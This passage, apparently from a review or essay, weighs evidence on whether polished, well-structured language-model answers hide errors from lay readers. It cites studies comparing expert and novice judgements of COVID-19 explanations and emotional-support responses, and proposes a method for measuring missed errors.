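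A difference between experts' and novices' preferences is weaker evidence that polish hides errors than a difference in the errors they catch. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), lay readers preferred a language model's well-structured explanations, even though the explanations scored lower on criteria derived from experts. But the criteria included persuasive strategies and appeals to moral values, so a low score doesn't mean they were wrong. Agreement between experts and novices is also inconclusive. Therapists and general users both found a language model's answers to mental health questions clearer than therapists' answers, which could mean that the answers were clearer or that both groups responded to the same polish.

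*What Users Cannot See* (2026) uses a more precise method. Lay people read a post from someone seeking emotional support and three AI responses to it, written in the model's default style, as a friend, and as a therapist. They judged how helpful each response was and whether it showed certain behaviours. The researchers compared these judgements with two experts' and calculated how often lay people noticed a behaviour that was present and how often they correctly said one was absent. A study of formatting could do the same with errors, comparing how often lay readers miss them in plain and in polished answers.
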